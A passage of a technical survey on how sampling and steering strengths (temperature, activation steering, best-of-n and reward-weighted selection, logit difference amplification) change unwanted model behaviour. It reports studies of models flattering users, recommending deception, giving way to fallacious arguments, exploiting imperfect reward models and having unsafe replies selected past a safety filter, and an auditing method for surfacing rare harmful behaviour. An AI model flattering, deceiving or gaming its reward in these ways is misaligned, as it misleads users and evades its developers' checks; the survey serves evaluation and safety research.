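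*DIF* (Yin and Huang, 2025) tested eight open models from 2024, including several versions of Llama 3, and found no clear pattern in how temperature affected bias. Yin and Huang told each model to answer as a member of various demographic groups, gave it 1,000 school maths problems, and measured how much its accuracy differed from its accuracy with a neutral persona. Their score runs from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning no bias. When temperature was raised from 0.2 to 1.0, the score fell from 76.9 to 58.2 for Llama 3.2 3B but rose from 70.1 to 75.8 for Mistral 7B.

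Random errors lower this score because it counts every deviation from the neutral persona, up or down. For a model that solves 350 of the 1,000 problems, chance alone could lower a perfect score of 100 to about 78. Yin and Huang reduced the noise by taking the most common of three answers. With many more samples, this procedure would also remove most of the temperature effect, because temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely when the answer is a single token.

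*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares models' answers to opinion surveys with those of real populations. At low temperatures, the models gave nearly the same answer every time to several questions, and higher temperatures restored much of the spread. Low temperatures therefore exaggerated the leading opinion, but a researcher who recorded only the most common answer would see little change.

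*SESGO* (2025), a test of stereotypes in Spanish, found that no temperature was consistently better across models such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek R1.

Very high temperatures are hard to test. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), most models became incoherent at T = 2. At T = 1.5, the open models' replies were readable, but more than 70 percent were in the wrong format and had to be discarded. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, 87 percent of LLaDA's outputs contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters at T = 1. None of these studies compares unwanted answers with equally rare harmless ones, so they can't show that high temperatures favour unwanted behaviour in particular.

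### Flattery, deception and emergent misalignment

Fewer studies have varied the temperature while measuring unwanted character traits, and those that did mostly found little change. *SPINE* (2026) tests whether a model abandons its position when a simulated user keeps arguing against it, mainly with fallacies. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way by the 25th turn in 91 to 93 percent of conversations at all four temperatures, with no steady trend. These rates leave little room for an increase, but the rates by the fifth turn were also similar across temperatures. Temperature changed the model's phrasing but had little effect on how often it gave way, so this tendency probably doesn't depend on a few chance words.

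*Beacon* (2025) measures flattery by asking a model which of two responses shows better reasoning. GPT-4o, Mixtral 8×7B and Gemma 2 27B were largely stable between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. At higher temperatures, some models stopped giving usable answers.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) varied the temperature of several OpenAI models from 0 to 1. The models' scores for deceptive behaviour and deceptive intention stayed largely the same.

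*Think Before You Lie* (2026) gives some reason to expect temperature to affect how often models recommend deception. The researchers sampled five answers per dilemma at T = 1, each recommending an honest or a deceptive course of action. When an initial answer was deceptive, the other answers were often honest, but initial honest answers changed much less often. This would happen if honesty were the more likely answer in most of the dilemmas where a model's answers vary. By the formula, a lower temperature should then make deception rarer in those dilemmas, but the study didn't vary the temperature.

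In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, comes to behave worse in a broad range of situations. No published study appears to have measured the rate of misaligned replies at different temperatures. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) is typical in sampling every reply at T = 1. It counts a reply as misaligned if another model scores it below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence.

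That coherence rule would complicate a sweep because more replies would fail the coherence test at high temperatures. Misaligned replies could then seem rarer simply because fewer of them were coherent. Researchers would need to report the misaligned share of both coherent replies and all replies.

### Models with a fixed temperature

Users can't change the temperature of some models. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* reports that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models accept only T = 1, so it used T = 1 for every model in its main experiments. *Expressing Social Emotions* found the same restriction on an OpenAI reasoning model in 2026.

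The restriction still affects research on recent systems. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (October 2026) tests seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for deception in software work. It uses T = 0 where the provider allows it and the provider's default otherwise, but does not list which models ran at which setting. Differences between the models' results could therefore partly reflect different temperatures.

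Default temperatures also vary between models. Vo and colleagues list 0.3 for Cohere's Command R, 0.6 for Llama 3.1 through a hosting service, and 1.0 for Gemini 1.5. A comparison "at default settings" can therefore put one model at its neutral setting and another well below it.

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can still run temperature sweeps. When a provider fixes T at 1 and applies no other sampling limits, sampling leaves the model's learned biases at the strength training gave them.

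## Side-effect measurements for activation steering

Unlike temperature, steering changes the activations that determine a model's output probabilities, so a vector meant for one behaviour can also shift others. Researchers have measured these side effects for dozens of behaviours at once and found that they are common. At moderate strengths, most don't look like general damage to the model. But some may come from the examples used to build the vector rather than from the model's existing tendencies.

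### Measuring every behaviour against every other

Ong and colleagues tested their 67 behaviours on three open models: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. The behaviours range from asking clarifying questions to making code more secure. They built each vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. Some vectors didn't reliably shift the behaviour they were built for. Ong and colleagues didn't count those behaviours as steered, but still checked whether other vectors affected them.

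They then looked for the widest range of steering strengths (α) that kept the text fluent. Steering could raise perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, by at most 20 percent, and the text couldn't become too repetitive. They chose five evenly spaced strengths within this range and generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at every strength. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scored each reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

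For every prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores as α increased. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and converted the result into a change in score:

side effect = width of the range of α × average slope

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
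| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The steering strengths range from negative to positive, so these effect sizes are differences between the strongest steering away from a behaviour and the strongest steering toward it. Relative to the unsteered model (α = 0), the median effect is about half as large, 0.10 to 0.13 points, which would be hard to notice in a single reply. The median also includes only the significant effects, and the experiment could rarely detect effects smaller than about 0.1 points across the full range.

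A few side effects are much larger. When Ong and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B toward explaining its policies clearly, its score for initiative (volunteering suggestions nobody asked for) rose by 1.09 points across the range.

The measurements are fairly repeatable. Side effects ranked similarly on two separate halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a second judge model agreed closely with the first. The evidence that people would agree with the judge is weaker. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the ratings met the team's preset agreement target for only four behaviours.

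### From terse to elaborate

One pattern accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in the side effects. Steering along it one way gives replies with more initiative, more examples and more preparatory teaching, while steering the other way gives punchier replies that stick to the question.

Differences in reply length explain at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, so the judge's scores don't simply reflect length. After Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, the pattern accounted for an even larger share of the variation. But vectors that lengthened replies more also tended to move them further toward elaboration, with a correlation of about 0.93.

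The examples used to build the vectors may be partly responsible. Showing empathy, stating assumptions and giving illustrations take extra words, so a prompt that expresses one of these behaviours probably also calls for a longer reply than a prompt that suppresses it. The difference between the two would then also push the model to write more, much as the skewed examples in the planted-correlation experiments added an unwanted topic. Repeating the experiment with pairs that call for equally long replies would test this.

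Replies from the unsteered models fit this explanation. When Ong and colleagues scored these replies on the same 67 behaviours, the strongest pattern accounted for only 9 to 10 percent of the variance and barely resembled the one that steering produced. The elaborate-to-terse pattern therefore does not just reflect which behaviours usually appear together in the models' replies.

The pattern doesn't explain everything. For about half of the significant side effects, most of the change remains after the pattern is removed, and at least 80 percent of all significant effects keep their direction.

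### Suppression and conflicting effects

Stronger steering often weakens behaviours that nobody meant to change. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points. Increasing the steering strength α therefore does not amplify everything the model has learned.

Most effects were close to linear in α. The departure from a straight line was statistically significant for 12 to 23 percent of prompts, depending on the model, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Fitting a curve instead typically explained only another 6 to 8 percent of the variance in scores. These results don't rule out the late rise in side effects that the saturation argument predicts, because the fluency limits may stop the sweep before the intended behaviour reaches its maximum.

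Two behaviours can also affect each other in opposite ways. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. Nearly all of these pairs on the two Gemma models, and 46 of the 53 on Qwen, also passed a stricter test.

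The linear readout allows this. Each effect depends on the overlap between one behaviour's steering vector, v, and the other behaviour's weights, u:

effect of steering A on B ∝ u_B · v_A

effect of steering B on A ∝ u_A · v_B

The two products involve different vectors, so they can have different signs. For example, thorough replies may have more room for caveats, while a vector for caveats may make replies shorter and more cautious.

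### Predicting side effects in advance

Cosine similarity between two steering vectors is a common but limited way to predict their side effects. It is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict cases where steering one behaviour increases a second, but steering the second decreases the first. In Ong and colleagues' tests on behaviours left out of the fitting, it explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best modified version explained 23 percent. Two vectors with low cosine similarity can still interfere with each other.

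Their own method estimates what happens to the vector as it passes through the next few layers. They record activations from ordinary replies and fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer. They also train a probe r for each behaviour, a set of weights that estimates the judge's score from the later activations. The forecast is then

predicted effect of A on B = r_B · (W v_A)

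This needs only 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered replies per model, whereas measuring all the side effects took about 128,000 steered ones.

In the tenth of cases where its forecasts were strongest, the method predicted the direction correctly 68, 78 and 71 percent of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50 to 58 percent of cases. But cosine similarity did almost as well in the tenth of cases where its own forecasts were strongest, at 66, 75 and 67 percent, and the difference could be due to chance.

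The new method is better than cosine similarity at ranking all the side effects of one vector. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also works for behaviours that have no working vector of their own. However, its strongest forecasts included only about a fifth of the largest side effects, so it can't replace testing the steered model.

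The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is affected than on which vector is used. The affected behaviour alone accounts for 34 to 49 percent of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour accounts for 5 to 15 percent. Some behaviours apparently shift under almost any steering, so someone with limited time could check those first.

### Steering and social bias

Ong and colleagues mostly measured how an assistant writes and handles requests. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) looked at social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model. The researchers steered with features, which are directions in the activations that a separate network had found automatically, instead of vectors computed from pairs of examples. They chose 29 features related to bias and politics and varied each from −20 to 20.

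Accuracy on a test of general knowledge changed little when any of the 29 features was steered at a strength between −5 and 5, but it fell sharply outside that range.

Within the usable range, one feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10 percent as its strength went from −5 to 5. It also raised the age bias score by 13 percent, although it doesn't usually respond to text about age. A feature's label describes the text in which it is active, which can differ from its effect when a researcher turns it up. This feature's label, "gender bias awareness", might have led someone to expect less bias.

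Political features had similar side effects. Turning an anti-abortion feature up from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points. A feature about immigrants taking jobs changed that share by only 3.9 points.

Other features reduced bias. Raising a "multiple perspectives" feature from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability bias score by 7 percent. A neutrality feature also lowered bias scores, but slightly reduced accuracy on the bias test.

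In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three open models to reduce bias or hallucination (invented or unsupported statements). In one setup, Qwen2.5 7B gave fewer stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions but agreed more often with openly toxic statements. Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers, to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering toward a benign goal sometimes also weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests.

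The direction of the political shift evidently depends on the model. A developer who tested a vector's side effects on Gemma would have learned little about what a similar vector does to Llama.

### Steering compared with prompting

A developer could instead ask for the behaviour in the prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared prompting with activation steering using SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics. They tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including two kinds of prompt and two kinds of further training. They used each method to bring a given concept into the model's replies, usually for 500 concepts.

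One metric scores how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2. Eleven others measure side effects, such as loss of fluency or mathematical ability. Yang and colleagues express each side effect as a share of its scale and average these shares, so a composite of 0.10 means the model got worse by an average of 10 percent of each metric's scale.

The concept and the side effects generally increased with steering strength. A-PSR is a learned method that imitates the effect of a prompt. At its chosen strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively.

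No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a tailored prompt without also causing larger side effects on average. That average weights the eleven metrics equally. Yang and colleagues also tried a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8 percent of them, still no other method beat the prompt on both counts. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89 percent on the 2B model and 92 percent on the 9B model.

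The table gives their results for 50 concepts with English prompts on the 9B model. Each score runs from 0 to 2, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

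The difference of averages, the simple kind of vector that Panickssery and colleagues used, increased the concept's expression less than half as much as the tailored prompt did and reduced relevance far more. A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt, so steering can still be useful when someone wants a very strong effect. Steering also has an α that can be adjusted, which a prompt lacks.

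Some of the lost relevance probably comes from the training examples. Yang and colleagues had a language model write pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without. Their instructions allowed the reply with the concept to be partly incoherent but asked for a natural answer in the other. A vector learned from these pairs may therefore also steer the model toward ignoring the question. The fixed prompt contains a similar instruction to bring in the concept even when it has nothing to do with the question, and replies written with that prompt also lost much of their relevance.

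The eleven side-effect metrics also cover social bias and truthfulness. Yang and colleagues measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, and truthfulness by having the model choose between a true answer and a plausible false one. They present these results only in graphs, without numerical values. The composite combines them with eight other measures, so a higher composite doesn't show that social bias increased. The bias score also ignores direction, so a model that switched from favouring a stereotype to favouring its opposite equally strongly would get the same score.

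### When steering is too strong

The intended behaviour can also weaken at high strengths. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of famous people. They varied the strength from 1 to 20 and had another model score the replies from 0 to 100.

The intended trait typically peaked at a low or moderate steering strength and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as steering strength increased and were close to zero at the highest strengths. A few behaviours, mostly simple formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

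Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting. These averages mix different behaviours and settings, so they don't show how much coherence steering loses at its best strength. For personality traits, steering scored 91 for the intended trait and prompting 88, but for famous people, steering scored only 51 and prompting 89. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's manner but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie.

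The best strength also depends on how many examples went into the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors from small sets of examples worked best at low strengths, while those from larger sets could be used at higher strengths. Averaging over more examples probably cancels some of the accidental differences between them.

The range of safe steering strengths can shrink when the prompts change. On the 2B model, Yang and colleagues chose strengths using English prompts, then tried them on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. When they steered with the difference of averages, the concept gain stayed at 0.31 points, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

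Steering can bring out a learned association at one strength and damage the model's output at a higher one. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Claude 3 Sonnet completes a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, the model offered versions with both "he" and "she". With the gender-bias feature set to 5, it chose "she" and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At 12, its answer drifted into the history of schoolteaching and contained grammatical errors, which would have made a bias count at that setting hard to interpret.

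### Learned associations or general damage?

Ong and colleagues tested random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength, and the scores changed by about 0.007 points. The median significant side effect of a real steering vector is roughly 30 times larger, which suggests that side effects are not mostly damage that almost any push of the same size would cause. But the random test covered just six combinations of direction and behaviour, so it is only a rough check.

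Yang and colleagues used a different control, a vector computed from training examples with shuffled labels. As the table shows, this vector did almost no harm on the 9B model, while the vector with correct labels lowered relevance by 0.38 points. If they didn't rescale the shuffled vector, it may also have been much shorter than the correctly labeled one, because most of the differences between two random groups of examples cancel.

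Neither control fully rules out damage, because networks can be more sensitive in some directions than in others. A real steering vector may point in a sensitive direction, where even a small push disrupts the model, while a random vector mostly misses such directions. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for which directions are more harmful to disturb.

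Reversing the vector is a better test. Damage should usually make a model worse in both directions, whereas the effect of an association should change sign. Ong and colleagues' method is well suited to separating the two, because their steering strengths are evenly spaced on both sides of zero. They measure side effects by the slope of a fitted line, so they report only changes that depend on the vector's direction. Damage that lowers a score equally at −α and α gives the line no slope and isn't counted.

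Yang and colleagues ran the same test for general knowledge on the 2B model. Some weak steering vectors improved accuracy slightly, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. General damage to the model wouldn't produce such a gain.

Damage should also affect many abilities at once. In Siu and colleagues' tests, steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2 percentage points on average. It changed social behaviours, such as flattery, and moral or political judgments by about 5 points in two models and more than 10 in the third. These tests excluded settings that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts. Without that limit, side effects often more than doubled, so the small effect on reasoning applies only to moderate steering.

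Prompting provides separate evidence because it doesn't intervene on the network's computation. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, asked eight models to adopt one of 13 styles, such as "friendly" or "expert", while keeping replies about the same length. A judge compared each reply with a neutral one on all 13 styles. In 56 percent of the pairs of different styles, asking for one style significantly changed how often the reply was rated above the neutral one on the other style, by at least 10 percentage points. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B was asked to be friendly in everyday conversation, its reply was judged more professional than the neutral one only 38 percent of the time.

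The political side effects appeared with prompts too. Claude 3 Sonnet gave anti-immigration answers 16 percent of the time when Durmus and colleagues told it that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51 percent of the time when they told it that it generally opposed abortion. The anti-abortion feature's effect on immigration answers therefore looks more like an association between political views than damage. But the association is uneven, because a prompt for strong support of abortion rights led to anti-immigration answers 41 percent of the time.

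Some of these associations may simply reflect what the words mean. A friendly reply can sound less professional to any reader, even if the model has no unusual bias. Ong and colleagues checked for the most obvious cases by finding pairs of behaviours that almost never appear together in unsteered replies. These pairs were no more common among the significant side effects than among all the pairs tested, so outright contradictions between behaviours don't explain the results.

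The evidence therefore suggests that side effects come from associations rather than damage as long as the text stays fluent, but it doesn't show that all of these associations come from the model. Siu and colleagues compared two ways of deriving and applying a vector to reduce the same kind of hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B. One method also reduced another kind of hallucination, while the other made it worse. If a side effect appears with vectors from several independent sets of examples, and also with a prompt, it is more likely to come from the model than from how the vector was built.

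## Tests of selection by an imperfect reward model

Developers train a reward model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, then use its scores to push a generator toward better outputs. They know the scores are only a proxy for quality. Researchers can measure quality separately to see how it changes as the push gets stronger.

### Two ways to turn up a reward

In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Reward-weighted sampling instead draws outputs with probability

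p_λ(y) ∝ p(y) exp(λ r(y))

where p(y) is the model's ordinary probability of output y, r(y) is the score and λ is the strength. The neutral settings are n = 1 and λ = 0. This is another tilted distribution. If p is the unprompted density and r is the logarithm of the implicit classifier, it is the idealised target of guidance, with λ in the place of w.

Best-of-n also tilts the model's distribution, but the tilt depends only on how the outputs rank. If a fraction u of the model's outputs score below a given output, best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by n u^(n − 1). At n = 10, the highest-scoring outputs become ten times as likely, while an output in the middle of the ranking becomes about one-fiftieth as likely.

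### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks whether a business plan will work, and the model has three possible answers. The shares, scores and true values are invented.

| Answer | Share at λ = 0 | Reward score | True value (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 60% | 0 | 4 |
| Useful | 39% | 1 | 8 |
| Flattering | 1% | 2 | 1 |

The reward model correctly scores the useful answer above the vague one, but it scores flattery highest of all. Raising λ gives these results:

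| λ | Vague | Useful | Flattering | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.41 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 35% | 61% | 4% | 0.70 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 15% | 72% | 14% | 0.99 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 5% | 63% | 32% | 1.28 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 1% | 41% | 58% | 1.56 | 3.9 |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 1.91 | 1.6 |

The average score keeps rising as λ increases, but the average true value peaks near λ = 1.7. The slope of the average true value at any λ equals the covariance between score and true value among the answers the model gives at that λ. At λ = 0, flattery is so rare that higher-scoring answers are better on average, and someone who tested the reward model on ordinary outputs would find it helpful. By λ = 2, flattery is common enough to make the covariance negative.

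The true value under best-of-n also peaks, at 7.4 when n = 7. It falls to 3.6 at n = 100, where there is a 63 percent chance that at least one candidate is flattering.

### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure such curves carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, selected outputs with a proxy, and scored those outputs with the gold model.

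For best-of-n, the gold score followed

gain in gold score = d (α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected outputs and the ordinary ones, and α and β are fitted constants (this α is not a steering strength). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

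If the score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian, stronger selection always raises the average true value, so random error alone needn't cause a fall. The true value rises by less than the score does, and by half as much if the noise and the true value have equal variance.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself. Strong selection will then favour length far beyond the point where it helps. Length is an unintended feature of the reward model in this case, and n controls how strongly it affects the output.

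Training the reward model on more data raises the peak gold score, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M) for both best-of-n and reward weighting. The paper's theory also implies that the best strength increases with M, so a value of n that suits one reward model may be too high for another trained on less data.

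### When the curve has a single peak

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, for many selection methods, the average true value either moves in one direction as the strength increases or changes direction exactly once. The proof requires that the true value stays within fixed limits and that raising the strength always makes a higher-scoring output more likely relative to a lower-scoring one. Best-of-n and reward weighting both meet the second condition.

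This claim is too broad as stated. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the strength. The claim fails if the example includes a fourth answer, with a true value of 10 and the highest score of all, that replaces one in every hundred flattering answers and so makes up one in 10,000 of the model's answers. Under best-of-n, the average true value then rises to 7.4 at n = 7, falls to about 1.5 at n = 500, and climbs to 9.9 at n = 50,000.

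For best-of-n and reward weighting, the conclusion holds if the true value changes direction only once as the score increases, as it does with three answers. If the true value first rises with the score and then falls, its average has at most one peak. That peak may lie below the neutral setting, and then any selection lowers the average.

### Choosing the strength

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune to find the peak. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores, which might come from a more expensive judge. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, then looks for the strength at which the slope of the average true score is zero. The slope is also zero at a low point, such as the one near n = 500 in the four-answer example, so a user should check the values on either side.

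HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and at very large λ the method is effectively ordinary best-of-n. A user can therefore generate many candidates without always taking the top-scoring one.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 replies to one prompt and made the proxy disagree with the true value only among the highest-scoring replies. As n increased, the true value rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peak. Even when the proxy and true value disagreed only in the top 5 percent, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10 percent more true value than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onward.

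They also trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a gold model, sometimes with 25 percent label noise, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 replies per prompt. In some runs the true value again rose and then fell, and an ordinary search over settings found a good strength. In others the proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, so the best strength was zero.

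### Two imperfect models in a row

Many systems first discard replies that a safety filter rejects, then choose the remaining reply that a reward model scores highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how errors in the two steps can combine when the filter lets through a few unsafe replies and the reward model ranks them above the safe ones.

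In their toy example, 39 percent of candidate replies are safe and pass the filter, 1 percent are unsafe but pass, and the filter rejects the rest. The safe replies have a higher true reward (0.8 against 0.2), but the unsafe replies' scores are five times as noisy. As n rises from 1 to 8,192, the share of unsafe selections rises from 2.3 to 99.96 percent. Choosing at random among the accepted replies keeps that share near its starting level.

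Noise can therefore cause a fall after all, if it is larger for the bad outputs. The unsafe replies have a lower average score but get most of the very highest scores. In the earlier example, strong guidance favoured the women in workshops for the same reason.

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 harmful prompts. They drew 256 replies to each prompt from Qwen2.5 7B, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used a separate classifier to decide which replies were really unsafe. The table splits the unsafe selections at n = 256 by whether any safe reply was available.

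| Reward model | Unsafe at n = 1 | Unsafe at n = 256 | No safe reply available | Unsafe reply outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

Both rows used the same candidates, filter decisions and safety labels, so the reward model alone determined whether stronger selection made the system more or less safe. The reversed classifier in the coloured-digit experiment had a similar effect on guidance.

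Wachi and colleagues also tried limiting how far selection can move away from the accepted replies. This caps the amplification but can't remove unsafe replies that the filter has already let through. It can also reduce the benefit of a helpful reward model. With Skywork, the limited method chose unsafe replies 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for ordinary best-of-n.

### Rewards in image generation

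Reward guidance in a diffusion model adds the gradient of a reward to the score at each denoising step. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, all using ImageReward, a model of human preferences, as the reward. GenEval is a separate test of whether the requested objects appear correctly.

| Method | ImageReward | CLIP score | GenEval |
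|---|---|---|---|
| No reward guidance | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.426 |
| Universal guidance | 0.326 | 0.262 | 0.355 |
| DATE | 0.364 | 0.274 | 0.438 |
| Best-of-N guidance | 0.506 | 0.280 | 0.511 |

Universal guidance, which applies the reward's gradient to the image, raised the reward but made the images match their prompts less well. The other two methods, DATE and Best-of-N guidance, used the same reward model, reached higher rewards and improved the match, so the reward model's errors can't fully explain the worse match under universal guidance. DATE applies the gradient to the prompt's embedding, while Best-of-N guidance uses no gradient and pulls several unfinished images toward whichever currently scores highest. Applying the gradient directly to the image can probably create patterns that the reward model scores too highly, as Nichol and colleagues suspected of CLIP guidance in GLIDE.

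Plain selection does less damage because it only picks among images the model would produce anyway. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) searched for the FLUX.1-dev images with the highest aesthetic score. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.79 to 6.38, while the CLIP score fell from 0.71 to 0.69. On a separate set of prompts, accuracy on textures fell from 0.629 to 0.583. But a language model's overall rating of the images rose from 84.3 to 86.0 out of 100. Selecting by average rank across three reward models gave a higher rating of 88.2.

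These comparisons turn the reward on or off but don't vary its strength. *CoDe* (2025) does vary it, by changing N, the number of candidates its method selects from during denoising, with a reward for images that compress well. As N rises to 100, the images stop looking natural and lose the content of the prompt, but the evidence is a set of example pictures.

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of steps used to optimise an image's starting noise for a reward. When the reward was for darkness, DNO, an existing method, produced almost black pictures that left out the white cat in the prompt. The paper's new method, which penalises departures from the model's usual images, reached lower aesthetic scores than DNO on prompts for animals but won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o. In a human study, it won 80.3 percent of comparisons with methods such as DNO.

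### Finding the best strength for guidance or steering

The link to guidance is especially close in *PCPO* (2025), which combines an image model with a version fine-tuned on a reward:

prediction = base prediction + λ (fine-tuned prediction − base prediction)

This is the guidance formula with the base model as the null branch. In the paper's example images, setting λ below 1 reduces the excesses that fine-tuning introduced, without retraining.

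Like a reward model, an implicit classifier and a steering vector are learned imperfectly, and raising w or α multiplies their errors along with the useful part. We can therefore often expect guidance and steering to have a best strength too. For example, the traits that Bas and Novak steered usually peaked at a low or moderate α.

It is harder to find that strength without a gold model. In the reward experiments, the researchers decide what counts as the true value and can measure it for every output. There is no such measure for "a photo of an engineer". A CLIP score may reflect the same stereotypes as the image model, and people who rate only how well a picture fits the prompt may give high ratings even if every picture shows a man in a hard hat. The w with the highest ratings could be one at which the share of women has already shifted a long way. To take gender into account, someone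 would first have to decide what share of women is right, then include it in the measure of true value.

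## Deliberate amplification of unwanted behaviour

If a stronger setting exaggerates what a model has learned, an auditor can raise it to look for unwanted behaviour. A harmful reply that appears once in 10,000 conversations probably won't appear in a test of 1,000, but it might if the setting is raised. Working out what that reply implies about the model's ordinary behaviour is harder.

### Amplifying the effect of training

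Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced a method now known as logit difference amplification. Goodfire is an interpretability company. Its method compares the logits of one model before and after a stage of training:

amplified logits = logits after + α (logits after − logits before)

The sampler draws a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models on the longer text and repeats. Here α is the strength of the amplification, not of a steering vector. The sampler reproduces the trained model at α = 0 and the earlier model at α = −1.

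This is the guidance formula with the earlier model as the null branch and w = 1 + α. In terms of probabilities,

amplified probability ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

Suppose training raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a factor of 100. At α = 1 the probability rises to about 1 percent, and at α = 2 to about 50 percent. If a token's probability was one in ten thousand both before and after training, it hardly changes. A high temperature would raise the probability of both tokens.

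The formula amplifies harmful and harmless changes alike. If training also made the model use more headings, amplification adds even more. Amplification can also hide harmful behaviour that training made less likely. If training reduced the probability of a harmful token from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, α = 1 reduces it further, to one in a million. To find behaviour that training suppressed, an auditor has to use values of α below −1.

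### Rare replies before and after amplification

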